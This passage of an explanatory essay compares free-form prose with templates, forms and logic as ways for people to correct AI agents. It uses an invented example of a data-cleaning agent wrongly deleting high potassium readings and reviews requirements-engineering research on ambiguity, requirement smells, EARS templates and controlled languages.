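# Free-form versus constrained language for correcting AI systems

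## What a correction is and the forms it can take

A correction is a message in which a person tells an AI system that its output, plan or behaviour is wrong and should change. The system may be a chatbot, a coding assistant or an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases and code. People usually write corrections in ordinary prose, but a designer can restrict the system to accept only a sentence built on a template, a set of labelled boxes or a statement in logic. Prose leaves room for doubts, exceptions and reasons, but the model may interpret it in a way the person never intended. A restricted form has fewer possible readings, but people can say less in it. Software engineers have argued for decades over how strictly to word a statement of what a program must do, and the argument matters again now that language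 models act on such statements directly.

### The potassium readings

In an invented example, an AI agent prepares a hospital's blood test data for a study. The agent deletes every potassium reading above 7.0 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) as an error. A kidney specialist reviews the result and writes: "Don't throw out the high potassiums, dialysis patients can really run that high, though some of these look haemolysed." In a haemolysed sample, blood cells have burst and released their potassium, which makes the reading falsely high.

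The agent and the specialist are made up, but the medicine is real, and a careful person might have written the agent's rule. *Short-Term Effects of Spironolactone/Hydrochlorothiazide on Respiratory Support in Preterm Infants* treated potassium above 7.0 mmol/L as implausible, though it dropped such values only in a secondary check. *Machine Learning Prediction of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia From Electronic Health Records* set its upper limit at 9.0. Dialysis patients do reach the disputed range. *Hyperkalaemia prevalence and dialysis patterns in Chinese patients on haemodialysis* (Ni, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measured 596 patients before a session and found readings up to 7.90, with 3.0% of the patients above 6.5. Haemolysis is the leading cause of sample rejection in clinical laboratories worldwide, according to *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection*.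 So the specialist is right on both counts, but the dialysis readings are a reason to keep high values and haemolysis is a reason to doubt them. Deleting a true value is the worse mistake, because a true reading above 6.5 to 7.0 carries a risk of fatal heart rhythm disturbance, as *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results* notes, and the agent's rule would therefore remove some of the patients in most danger.

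Agents that clean data face this kind of choice, and they often get it wrong. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data and tried seven set-ups for finding them. The best set-up with a language model scored 0.421 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. A fixed program that only profiled the data scored 0.561.

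### What sets a correction apart

An initial instruction defines a task before any work exists, whereas a correction comes later and refers to something the system has done or proposes to do. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes them by timing, with instructions before the action and corrective feedback after it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates language that gives feedback from language that defines the task. The same words, such as "Keep potassium readings above 7.0", can serve as either an initial instruction or a correction, but as a correction they also tell the agent that its reasons for deleting those readings were bad.

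A rating indicates how good a system's output was, but not what to change. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of rankings, which much language-model training relies on. They argue that learning that answer A beats answer B reveals little about the quality of either, or about how to improve them. Turning words into a rating discards this information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one simple method, a sentiment classifier that converts a remark to −1, 0 or +1. The specialist's message would presumably become −1, losing the information about potassium, dialysis and haemolysis.

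A demonstration shows the right behaviour from scratch, as if the specialist had cleaned the table personally and handed it over. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts the contrast in symbols. Write ξ for a stretch of the system's behaviour. A demonstration is a fresh stretch that comes from the expert's own way of acting, whatever the system did before, and the usual assumption is that it is the best possible. A correction is a change Δξ to behaviour that the system has already shown, such that

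ξ + Δξ > ξ,

where > means "is better than". The correction has to improve matters and need not make them perfect.

That formula fits a person who pushes a robot's arm into a better position. It fits the kidney specialist less well, because the specialist supplies no Δξ. The message contains a complaint and some facts about patients and samples, and the agent has to work out which rows to restore. Borges and colleagues sort the content of feedback into four types: how the learner did, what the right answer looks like, what to do next, and supplementary information, which they call peripheral. The specialist's opening words cover how the agent did and what to do next, but the message never shows what the right answer looks like. The facts about dialysis and haemolysis count as peripheral, though a doctor would call them the substance of the objection.

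### From prose to logic

A free-form correction has no imposed vocabulary, grammar or fields. Constrained language is any form that limits what a person can write, and it comes in several degrees. One of the mildest is the template, a sentence with fixed words and slots to fill, such as "When [event], the [system] shall [response]". Developers who direct coding agents already use templates of this sort: Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, list them among the usual contents of the specifications that such agents work from. In a template, the specialist's objection might read:

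*When a dialysis patient's potassium reading exceeds 7.0 mmol/L, the agent shall keep the reading.*

This is easier to test than the original because it names the actor and the action and replaces the vague "high" with a number. But it omits the haemolysed samples, so it now requires the agent to keep readings that the specialist suspects are false. A second sentence could cover them ("When a sample is haemolysed, the agent shall flag the reading"), provided that somebody can say how the agent should recognise one. Central laboratories can report a haemolysis index, which measures the free haemoglobin in a sample. The blood gas analysers that *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results* discusses cannot detect haemolysis, although at least one newer model can. The agent therefore could not apply the second sentence to some of the hospital's readings.

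Named fields break the objection into labelled parts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Potassium readings above 7.0 mmol/L |
| Fault | The agent deleted them as errors |
| Action | Keep |
| Patients | On dialysis |
| Exception | Samples that look haemolysed |
| Action for the exception | Flag for review |
| Reason | Dialysis patients can have true readings this high |

Here the exception for haemolysed samples is kept, because an empty box marked "Exception" prompts the writer to think of some. A program can also read the entries one at a time. But the form now contains a decision that the specialist never made. The original message doesn't specify what should happen to a haemolysed sample, and "Flag for review" is there because the box had to be filled in. A designer could tighten the form further by offering a fixed list of actions. Fadlallah's agents chose among six: safe repair,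 conditional repair, flag only, preserve, human review and reject repair. Such a list prevents much vagueness, but it also forces someone to choose between "flag only" and "human review" when they may see no difference.

Controlled natural languages, deliberately restricted versions of a language such as English that its speakers can still largely understand, lie between these forms and formal logic. In logic the objection could become, for every reading r:

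potassium(r) > 7.0 ∧ dialysis(r) ∧ ¬haemolysed(r) → keep(r)

Under this rule, an agent must keep a reading if the value is above 7.0, the patient is on dialysis and the sample is not haemolysed. Software can check such a rule against others for contradictions, but "look haemolysed" must first be reduced to yes or no. The rule also does not cover haemolysed samples or patients who are not on dialysis, so an agent could delete all of those readings and still comply.

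Expressiveness, the variety of things a form of language can express, shrinks along this range. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that simple, explicit feedback can suit closed tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, while open-ended tasks need something richer. A task that looks closed, such as cleaning a table of blood tests, can turn out to be open-ended when a specialist objects to the result. Someone must eventually turn that objection into an exact rule, because a program either deletes a row or does not. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's *Requirements Engineering* argues that all software has to connect informal needs to formal program behaviour somewhere, so the question is when to formalise. A template or form requires the expert to formalise the correction while writing it, whereas free prose leaves this to the model, usually out of the expert's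 sight.

### Where a correction can fail

There are four points at which a correction can go wrong on its way from the expert's head to the agent's later work.

An expert may be unable to put the needed knowledge into words. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook observe that experts often have a lot of tacit knowledge they cannot inspect, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do. For example, a specialist may recognise a haemolysed sample from how the other results look, but be unable to state a rule for doing so. Breaux and Singhal argue that a model is unlikely to supply the missing knowledge, because knowledge that nobody writes down is scarce in training text.

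A correction may be ambiguous because of a word, the grammar or the situation. "Some of these" might mean some of the deleted rows or some high readings in general. "Don't throw out" might or might not allow the agent to move the readings to a separate file.

A model may understand a correction and still not carry it out. Here, *execution reliability* means how often a model does what the correction meant, across repeated runs and rewordings. Adding detail does not always improve it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) used 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that performance fell when all of a task's requirements were put into a single prompt. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' limited ability to follow long, complex instructions.

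The model may also apply the correction to the wrong cases. A correction's scope is the set of cases it is meant to apply to, and people often leave it unstated. Feedback can concern a single action, a longer stretch of work or the system's behaviour as a whole, and the specialist's sentence doesn't specify which. The agent might restore this month's readings but delete next month's. It might also lift the limit for every patient in the hospital, including newborns, although *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* advises analysts to check values within subgroups whose plausible ranges differ.

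All four failures can look the same to the specialist, who opens the table and finds the readings still wrong, but they need different remedies. A stricter template may remove a double meaning, but it doesn't help an expert who cannot put the knowledge into words, and its fixed slots may make that problem worse.

### What requirements engineering can lend

Much of the evidence on how wording goes wrong comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for and writes it down so that others can build it. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook favour Pamela Zave's definition of the field, which covers the real-world goals of software, the precise specifications that should serve those goals, and how both change over time. A correction raises the same problems on a small scale, because someone who knows the goal has to word it for someone else to carry out,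 and the result has to hold for later cases too.

Language models have made the resemblance closer. Breaux and Singhal write that requirements, which once guided human programmers, increasingly instruct software agents. They also report that people who write prompts often have to articulate their own tacit knowledge and add it to the prompt to fix unwanted output, which is effectively a form of correction.

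Two linked studies have tested whether the field's findings carry over, using requirement smells, which are wording patterns, such as passive voice or a vague verb, that signal a possible fault in a requirement. For *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 requirements for five simple games, made faulty versions of 72 of them, and asked two models whether given code implemented each one. With clean wording, the models were right about 95% of the time. For every additional 10% of requirements with a smell, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When the models had to pick out the exact lines of code, smells made no statistically significant difference.

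Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, reused 74 of those requirements and had models write the games. More smells generally went with more failed tests, though clean requirements could still produce faulty code. The researchers judged code generation the more sensitive task. It is also the closer parallel to correction, since a correction also asks a model to act. The models in both studies date from 2024, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models. It is safer to borrow requirements engineering's catalogue of ways a sentence can mislead, and to measure again how much each one harms a language model's work.

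One reason for caution is that the field's readers were mostly people, who could ask questions. At the bank in *Requirements Quality vs Process and Stakeholders' Well-being* (2022), developers and testers dealt with poor requirements chiefly by talking to colleagues, which took time but caught misunderstandings before they reached the software. Language models can ask questions too, and sometimes do, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models showed little uncertainty when they interpreted sentences that left out important things. A model may also give different outputs for the same prompt, as *Promptware Engineering* (2025) points out, so one good result is weak evidence that the wording was sound.

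A correction can also leave out more than a requirements document can, because it is a line or two about something both sides have in front of them. A requirements document has to make sense to a reader who took no part in the original discussion, perhaps years later. For example, "the high potassiums" would be a poor phrase in a specification, but it is clear enough to an agent that has just listed the rows it deleted. The phrase may become unclear when next month's data arrive.

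## How one sentence comes to have several meanings, and when that does harm

The 500 most used English words average 23 meanings each, according to a count from the Oxford English Dictionary cited in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001). Readers seldom notice, because the rest of the sentence and their knowledge of the subject usually leave only one meaning that makes sense. When more than one meaning still makes sense, the cause can be a word, the grammar, the logic of the sentence, a missing boundary or the situation in which someone says it.

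### Where double meanings come from

*Lexical ambiguity* comes from a single word. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the example of a program that must pick out the strings containing a given "pattern". The pattern could be literal text or a regular expression, a code that stands for a whole family of texts. If the pattern is "a*", a regular-expression search of "aaa" finds a match, but a literal search finds nothing because the string has no asterisk. Words with several related meanings cause more trouble than words like "bank", whose meanings are so different that context separates them. In an example from Kamsties and colleagues, an alarm that someone has "turned off" may have stopped sounding for the moment, or it may no longer be able to sound at all. An AI agent told to "turn off the outlier filter" would face the same ambiguity.

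In *syntactic ambiguity*, the grammar allows the words to group in more than one way. Kamsties and colleagues give the example "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours". If the last five words belong with "show", the product displays the current weather for a day. If they belong with "weather", it displays a forecast. Yang and colleagues also count unclear pronouns as syntactic ambiguity. In the kidney specialist's message about potassium, "these" in "some of these look haemolysed" could mean all the high readings or only those from dialysis patients.

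*Semantic ambiguity* remains even when the grammar is clear. "All sections have a hallway", another example from Kamsties and colleagues, could describe a building with one shared hallway or one with a hallway in each section. An agent told to "set a potassium limit for all patient groups" could set one limit for everybody or a different one for each group.

*Vagueness* is the lack of a clear boundary or a necessary detail. "High" is vague, since a reading of 6.8 mmol/L might or might not qualify. The specialist can still be understood because the agent has just deleted everything above 7.0, which suggests where the boundary lies.

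*Pragmatic ambiguity* is uncertainty about what a person is trying to do by saying something. Kamsties and colleagues discuss a statement that the doors of a lift never open at a floor unless the lift is standing there. It could describe an existing mechanical lock or tell programmers to build that safeguard into the software. Programmers who take it as a description will leave the safeguard out. The specialist's remark that "dialysis patients can really run that high" is similarly ambiguous. On its face it states a medical fact, but it could be a reason to keep every high reading or a limit on which ones to keep.

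Yang and colleagues exclude pragmatic ambiguity from their work because descriptions of a single function rarely contain implied intentions. But people who object to a piece of work often state a fact and expect the recipient to infer what follows from it. Ambiguity that depends on context can also be a much larger problem than purely linguistic ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues mention a requirements document in which reviewers reported 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that only someone who knew the project's context could have spotted.

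### A test that uses programs

Yang and colleagues wanted to separate ambiguities that affect code from those that don't. Let R be a requirement, 𝕀(R) the set of all its plausible interpretations, and F_I what a program does if it follows interpretation I. The requirement is ambiguous for code generation only when

∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) such that F_I ≠ F_I′,

and two programs count as different when at least one input separates them:

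F_I ≠ F_I′ ⇔ ∃ x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

A requirement counts as ambiguous only if it has two plausible readings and the resulting programs give different answers on some input. If two readers picture different methods that always produce the same output, the requirement is not ambiguous in this sense.

One of their examples is a request for a program that takes a list of whole numbers and removes "duplicate occurrences", keeping the rest in order. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one programmer might remove every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 5]. Another might keep the first copy of each number and remove the later ones, which leaves [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both readings are reasonable. Both programs return [1, 2, 3] unchanged, so a tester who tried only lists without repeats would never discover the problem.

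The same test works on the specialist's message. The agent could restore every high reading or only those from dialysis patients, with or without an exception for haemolysed samples. That gives four interpretations. The following table shows which of four hypothetical readings that the agent had deleted would be restored under each one.

| Deleted reading | Restore all | Restore all unless haemolysed | Dialysis only | Dialysis only, unless haemolysed |
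|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4, on dialysis, sound sample | Restore | Restore | Restore | Restore |
| 7.6, on dialysis, haemolysed | Restore | Leave out | Restore | Leave out |
| 7.3, not on dialysis, sound sample | Restore | Restore | Leave out | Leave out |
| 7.9, not on dialysis, haemolysed | Restore | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

No two columns match, so the message is ambiguous. But if this month's data contained only readings like the one in the top row, all four programs would produce the same table, and the ambiguity would do no harm until a different kind of patient or sample turned up.

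The definition offers no procedure for deciding which interpretations are plausible, so that is left to judgement. Yang and colleagues say that a request for "the product of the digits" of a number could mean all the digits or only the odd ones, which for 3526 gives 180 or 15. Few readers would think of odd digits unless someone had mentioned them, so this looks more like a missing instruction than a sentence with two meanings. The definition also treats all differences alike, so a change in column order counts as much as losing a true reading from a patient in danger.

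### Harmless ambiguity and silent misreading

Harmful ambiguity is wording with at least two plausible readings that lead to different behaviour. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, Nuseibeh, de Roeck and Willis, 2006) distinguishes it from innocuous ambiguity, where a sentence allows several analyses but people all understand it the same way. Innocuous ambiguity is very common. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) ran 102 Dutch requirements from a failed software project through Alpino, a program that lists the possible grammatical structures of a sentence, for their case study *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*. The average was 33 structures per requirement, even with the count capped at 50. Three professionals nevertheless agreed on a single meaning for 36 of the requirements.

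Readers can agree on what a sentence means and still miss an ambiguity. One of those requirements asked for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages", and the three professionals took this to mean the difference between the two values as a percentage. As de Bruijn and Dekkers observe, that leaves open which value to divide by. If a patient's potassium rises from 5.0 to 6.0, the increase is 20% of the old value but about 17% of the new one. The readers had no disagreement to discuss, but two programmers could have written programs that gave different answers.

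In a silent misreading, a reader picks the wrong meaning without noticing that there were others. Requirements engineers call this unconscious disambiguation. Kamsties and colleagues take their main example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey. A control system had to shut off some pumps if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level goes up and down, this could mean the average level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to large values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without realising they had made a choice. Suppose that waves move the surface between 98 and 110 metres every second. The average is then well above 100, but the minimum in any four seconds is 98, so the pumps keep running while the tank gets dangerously full.

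Those engineers were competent and were following the habits of their trade. According to Kamsties and colleagues, engineers in many other branches would normally have chosen the root mean square. Expertise can make a misreading harder to notice, because the familiar meaning comes to mind so quickly. For the same reason, they see little use in checklists that ask whether a requirement is ambiguous. The most effective check they describe is to give the requirement to several people, ask each of them what it means and compare the answers. They consider this practical only for small sets of requirements, but a correction is a very small set.

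Formal notation doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. An engineer who misunderstands a sentence and then translates it into logic produces a requirement that Kamsties and colleagues call "unambiguously wrong". The customer knows what the sentence meant but often can't read the notation well enough to catch the mistake. *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kamsties and others in which students turned prose requirements into more formal ones and got 20–37% of the ambiguous pronouns wrong.

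It therefore matters who translates an objection into a choice from a list of actions. A specialist who chooses "Keep" knows what they meant by the objection, but an agent that fills in the list from the specialist's prose may have misread it, and the completed list would not show the mistake.

### A failed project under examination

De Bruijn and Dekkers studied a cancelled software project because many people believe that ambiguous requirements ruin such projects, but the two had found little data to support this. The project began in December 2007, with requirements that seemed unclear from the start. It was estimated at 10,000 hours and took more than 40,000, or about 21 person-years. It was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team had found over 100 issues serious enough to block acceptance. The contractor was convinced that ambiguity had caused many of them.

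To measure the ambiguity, the researchers sampled 102 of the document's 279 requirements, in proportion to the size of each category. The three professionals, who knew nothing about the project, spent two and a half days writing down what they thought each requirement meant. They then met to compare notes and had to support any difference with an argument or an example. They agreed on 36 requirements, but had two interpretations of 41 and three of 25, so they read 66 in more than one way. A separate review with a checklist found ambiguity in 82 of the 102. Vagueness was the most common type and affected 58 requirements.

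De Bruijn and Dekkers then checked how much damage the ambiguity had done. The testers had reported 256 issues, of which 125 were blocking or urgent. De Bruijn and Dekkers set aside 16 of the 125 that concerned matters such as incomplete documentation, which left 109. They examined five that looked likely to have come from ambiguity and another 35 chosen at random. They blamed ambiguity for an issue only if the program satisfied the requirement on one valid reading, the testers had rejected it based on another, the testers were not simply asking for a different design, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

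| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature that existed but that the testers didn't know about | 3 |
| Problem that nobody could reproduce | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguity | 1 |

Ambiguity caused only one issue, which concerned a requirement that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor never learned what the customer would accept as reasonable. Making the programs faster took roughly 550 hours, or about 2% of the budget overrun. The project also spent 180 budgeted hours on workshops to clarify the requirements, or about 39 minutes for each of the 279 requirements.

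The researchers had deliberately included the five most suspicious issues, so the sample was, if anything, tilted towards finding ambiguity. This makes the low count more convincing. The figure of 27 for wrong implementation is less solid. When de Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of those issues, they could find no matching requirement for nine. The contractor had accepted the testers' complaints as reasonable and fixed the program. Together with the five missing requirements, this means that in at least 14 of the 40 issues the testers wanted something the document never mentioned. Omission was evidently a much bigger problem than double meaning. The ambiguity's effect before testing began is harder to judge, because the project's records don't show how much of the overrun was spent working out what the text meant.

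De Bruijn and Dekkers also picked five requirements at random from those identified as ambiguous by both the panel and the checklist, and spent about half a day rewriting them according to published rules. The panel then agreed on the meaning of four. The average length had risen from 25 words to 46, but the readers had no difficulty with the longer versions. The fifth requirement was still vague, because making it precise would have meant prescribing a particular solution, and the customer had wanted to leave that choice open. Nobody checked whether the new versions said what the customer had intended, so the trial showed only that careful rewriting can get readers to agree with one another.

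Three years later, *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Daniel Berry, one of its authors, had also co-written the 2001 paper with the water-tank example, so a lack of interest in the problem can't explain the result. In their review of earlier work, Frattini and colleagues take the two studies as evidence that ambiguity in general has a negligible effect on later stages of development, but two studies are very little evidence for a general conclusion.

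### Which wordings mislead people

Ambiguity may be too broad a category, since some wordings could be dangerous while others are harmless. Requirement smells, such as passive voice or a vague verb, are an attempt to be more specific. A smell is only a warning, and somebody still has to decide whether there is a problem in each case. *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells* (Gentili and Falessi, 2025) cites a review that counted 41 tools for detecting smells. There is much less research on whether smells do damage. In an earlier review by Frattini and colleagues, only 18% of publications used empirical evidence to establish the effect of a quality defect.

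Passive voice is one of the few smells that researchers have tested repeatedly. Writing guides warn against it because it can hide who is supposed to act. For example, "The realtor shall be notified" leaves out who or what should notify the realtor. In *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014) asked students to draw domain models, which are diagrams of the people and things in a requirement and the connections between them. Each student worked from seven requirements, either all passive or all active, and the researchers analysed the work of 15 participants.

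The students with passive sentences missed an average of 7.88 connections, compared with 4.14 for those with active sentences. They also missed slightly more actors (1.00 against 0.43) and objects (2.00 against 1.29), but these differences were not statistically significant. So the students could usually work out from context who was acting, even though the writing guides warn that passive sentences make this unclear. They had more trouble seeing how the parts of the requirement fitted together.

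Even that result weakened under a second analysis. Anyone who leaves an object out of a diagram must also leave out its connections, and the original analysis hadn't allowed for this. Frattini and colleagues accounted for this and for the students' experience in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024). Passive voice still appeared to increase the number of missing connections slightly, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there might have been no effect.

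Frattini and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 25 people from industry and universities. Each participant drew models for four requirements: one with no planted fault, one in the passive voice, one with an ambiguous pronoun and one with both faults. In one requirement, the system had to store research objects "in a document database if it contains a CC license". The word "it" is meant to refer to the research object but could grammatically refer to the database. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to predict how often each fault would lead to more or fewer errors than clean wording.

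| Fault in the wording | Kind of error | More errors than clean wording | Fewer errors than clean wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | Missing connections | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Passive voice | Wrong connections | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Ambiguous pronoun | Missing connections | 51.2% | 20.2% |
| Ambiguous pronoun | Wrong connections | 44.6% | 5.2% |

Ambiguous pronouns made a large difference to the number of wrong connections, while passive voice made almost none. A likely reason is that when a passive sentence leaves out who or what acted, readers can work it out from context or at least notice that it's missing. With an ambiguous pronoun, they may immediately pick the wrong noun. If so, pronouns are a common source of misreadings that go unnoticed, and an expert who has time to fix only one thing in a correction should replace "it" and "these" with nouns.

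The harm also depends on the reader. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues contrast the student experiment with a study at a company, where practitioners rarely saw passive-voice requirements as a problem because they knew the product well enough to fill in what was missing. They argue that the harm from a smell depends on the subject matter, how the team works and whether someone is available to resolve the doubt.

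Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, tested five automated methods for finding the code that implements a given requirement. They labelled 189 descriptions for 28 supposed defects. Sentences that didn't begin with a noun phrase, and so might leave unclear who was acting, made the methods less accurate. Implementation details, which writing guides tell people to leave out, made them more accurate. The defects that affected accuracy also differed between methods. Hey and Frattini hold that a supposed defect counts as one only if it harms some later activity.

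### Why engineers still worry about ambiguity

Engineers at MBDA Italy, a defence company, take ambiguity much more seriously than the cancelled project seems to justify. Gentili and Falessi interviewed ten of them, and eight placed ambiguity among the three most severe smells. Eight also chose unverifiability, meaning nobody can test whether the system meets the requirement. In a survey of 58 people at the company, both smells again ranked among the most severe, and respondents thought ambiguity was the most frequent. One interviewee described a requirement that a computation should run "fast". Without a time limit, the system could pass its tests and then malfunction in use. The "reasonable time frame" in the Dutch document has almost the same fault.

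These are opinions from one company that works on safety-critical systems, and Gentili and Falessi did not measure actual damage. They asked respondents how bad each smell was, whereas de Bruijn and Dekkers counted the faults that remained after a long effort to prevent them. An ambiguity can be very dangerous if nobody deals with it and still cause few failures in a project where people do. Almost all respondents (95%) agreed that the severity of a smell varies between kinds of project.

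The Dutch developers knew from the start that the text was unclear, so they held workshops with the customer and wrote a detailed design. They succeeded in dealing with the ambiguity, which surprised de Bruijn and Dekkers, because the customer never formally approved the design and the testers, who had little contact with the developers, worked from the original requirements. The researchers suggest that a document that looks bad prompts people to find out what it means, while one that looks good might give them false confidence, making its ambiguities more likely to go unnoticed. They call this speculation, but it fits the water-tank case, where the sentence seemed perfectly clear.

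*Requirements Quality Research* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with an invented example. A customer forgets to say whether a feature is for receptionists or patients. If everyone shares an office, the developer will probably hear the answer in conversation, but a developer on a team spread around the world is more likely to guess.

### Readers that do not ask

An AI agent that acts on a correction immediately is in a worse position than the distant developer, who could have asked for clarification by email. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model usually has to produce one program from its input, so it commits to one interpretation whether or not it has detected the others. In their tests, ambiguity lowered every model's performance.

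The figures from the Dutch project give a rough idea of what the workshops may have been worth. Suppose that a reader never asks questions and picks at random among the interpretations that the panel found, one of which is always correct. It would be wrong half the time on the 41 requirements with two interpretations and two thirds of the time on the 25 with three:

41 × 1/2 + 25 × 2/3 ≈ 37.

That is more than a third of the 102 requirements. A good model should do considerably better than chance, because it can use context and knowledge of the subject. But the calculation shows why the low count of failures in 2010 is little reassurance if an agent doesn't ask questions. The text was just as ambiguous for the people who read it, and they avoided most of the consequences by talking to the customer.

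If de Bruijn and Dekkers are right about false confidence, neat corrections carry their own risk. The specialist's original message is visibly untidy, with its "some of these" and "though", and an attentive agent might stop to check. The template version leaves out the doubt about haemolysed samples and gives the agent no reason to check.

Asking need not take long. In the potassium example, the four interpretations differ on only two points, so two yes-or-no questions would be enough to choose between them. Should the agent restore high readings from patients who are not on dialysis? Should it restore readings from samples that look haemolysed? An ambiguity that someone notices can also be a clue to knowledge that the speaker has left unsaid, a connection that *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) explored.

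## How constrained languages limit what a sentence can mean

Constrained languages make it hard to write an ambiguous sentence, whereas a clarifying question removes an unwanted meaning after the sentence is written. Their designers restrict the vocabulary or the grammar, supply templates, add guidance on filling them in, or give each sentence a translation into logic. Many languages combine several of these methods.

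### Fewer words and fewer constructions

Basic English, which Charles Ogden published in 1930, has 850 root words. Only 18 of them are verbs, so writers have to use "put in" instead of "insert". *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) describes 100 controlled languages based on English and traces more than 20 of them to Basic English. But a short word list doesn't remove much ambiguity by itself, because the most common words, such as "get" and "take", tend to have many meanings.

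Later designers also limited what each word could mean. In the 1970s Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, wanted its English manuals to be readable by mechanics who between them spoke more than 50 languages. Its Fundamental English had 800 to 1,000 words with one defined meaning each, so "right" could only mean the opposite of "left". Simplified Technical English, used in the aerospace industry, has a dictionary that fixes each word's meaning and part of speech. A dictionary like this could settle one of the doubts about the kidney specialist's message by defining "keep" as "leave in the table that the study will analyse". The agent could then no longer comply by moving the high potassium readings to a separate file.

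Software can enforce such a vocabulary. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies and found three ways of storing one. A data dictionary lists terms with their definitions, an ontology also records how the concepts are related, and a domain model adds details such as data types and constraints. With an ontology, editing software can suggest terms that fit a particular slot, such as the names of known systems where the sentence needs a system.

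Constrained languages use grammar rules to ban constructions that cause misunderstanding. Simplified Technical English bans strings of more than three nouns, which readers can group in different ways. *Linguine* (2025) describes a programming language in controlled English whose compiler rejects programs with pronoun errors before they run. Checking pronouns is sensible because they caused more problems than passive voice in the experiment by Frattini and colleagues.

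A rule achieves little if nobody can check whether it is followed. Caterpillar's Fundamental English included the rule "Avoid long and complicated sentences", but people can disagree about what counts as long. The company abandoned the language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the guidelines, and later developed a successor with enforceable rules.

### The EARS sentence types

Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published the best-known set of templates, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), in 2009. The table shows the EARS sentence types as Darif and colleagues list them, with invented examples from the potassium case.

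| Type | Fixed form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | The [system] shall [response] | The agent shall record every reading that it deletes. |
| Event-driven | When [trigger], the [system] shall [response] | When a new batch of readings arrives, the agent shall check the units. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response] | If a sample is haemolysed, then the agent shall flag the reading. |
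| State-driven | While [state], the [system] shall [response] | While a specialist is reviewing the table, the agent shall leave it unchanged. |
| Optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall [response] | Where the analyser reports a haemolysis index, the agent shall store the index with the reading. |
| Complex | A combination of these keywords | While a patient is on dialysis, when a potassium reading exceeds 7.0 mmol/L, the agent shall keep the reading. |

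*ImReq* (2026), which presents a tool for checking requirements, counts only five sentence types because it leaves out complex sentences. The specialist's correction needs a complex sentence because it combines a continuing state (dialysis) with an event (a high reading).

The keyword also carries meaning. EARS reserves "if ... then" for unwanted events, although "when" and "if" are often interchangeable in everyday English. A reader who knows EARS can therefore tell from the keyword alone whether an event is normal. The specialist complained that the agent had treated high readings as faults, so "when" suits the dialysis readings and "if" suits the haemolysed samples.

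Rupp's template makes clear who or what starts an action by using separate wordings for what a system does by itself, what it lets a user do and what it does in response to another system. "The agent shall restore the readings" requires the agent to act, whereas "The agent shall provide the specialist with the ability to restore the readings" requires only a way for the specialist to do it, such as a button. The specialist's original message could have meant either.

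Neither template does much to restrict what may go in its slots. "Keep the reading" is as vague inside an EARS sentence as outside it. Veizaga, Shin and Briand's main objection to EARS, in *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023), is that its slots are so broad that they allow ambiguous free text.

Their alternative is Rimay, a controlled language that Veizaga, Alferez and colleagues (2020), in *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements*, developed with Clearstream, a financial company in Luxembourg. Every Rimay sentence has this structure, with the optional parts in brackets:

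[scope] [conditions] actor + modal verb + [not] + response

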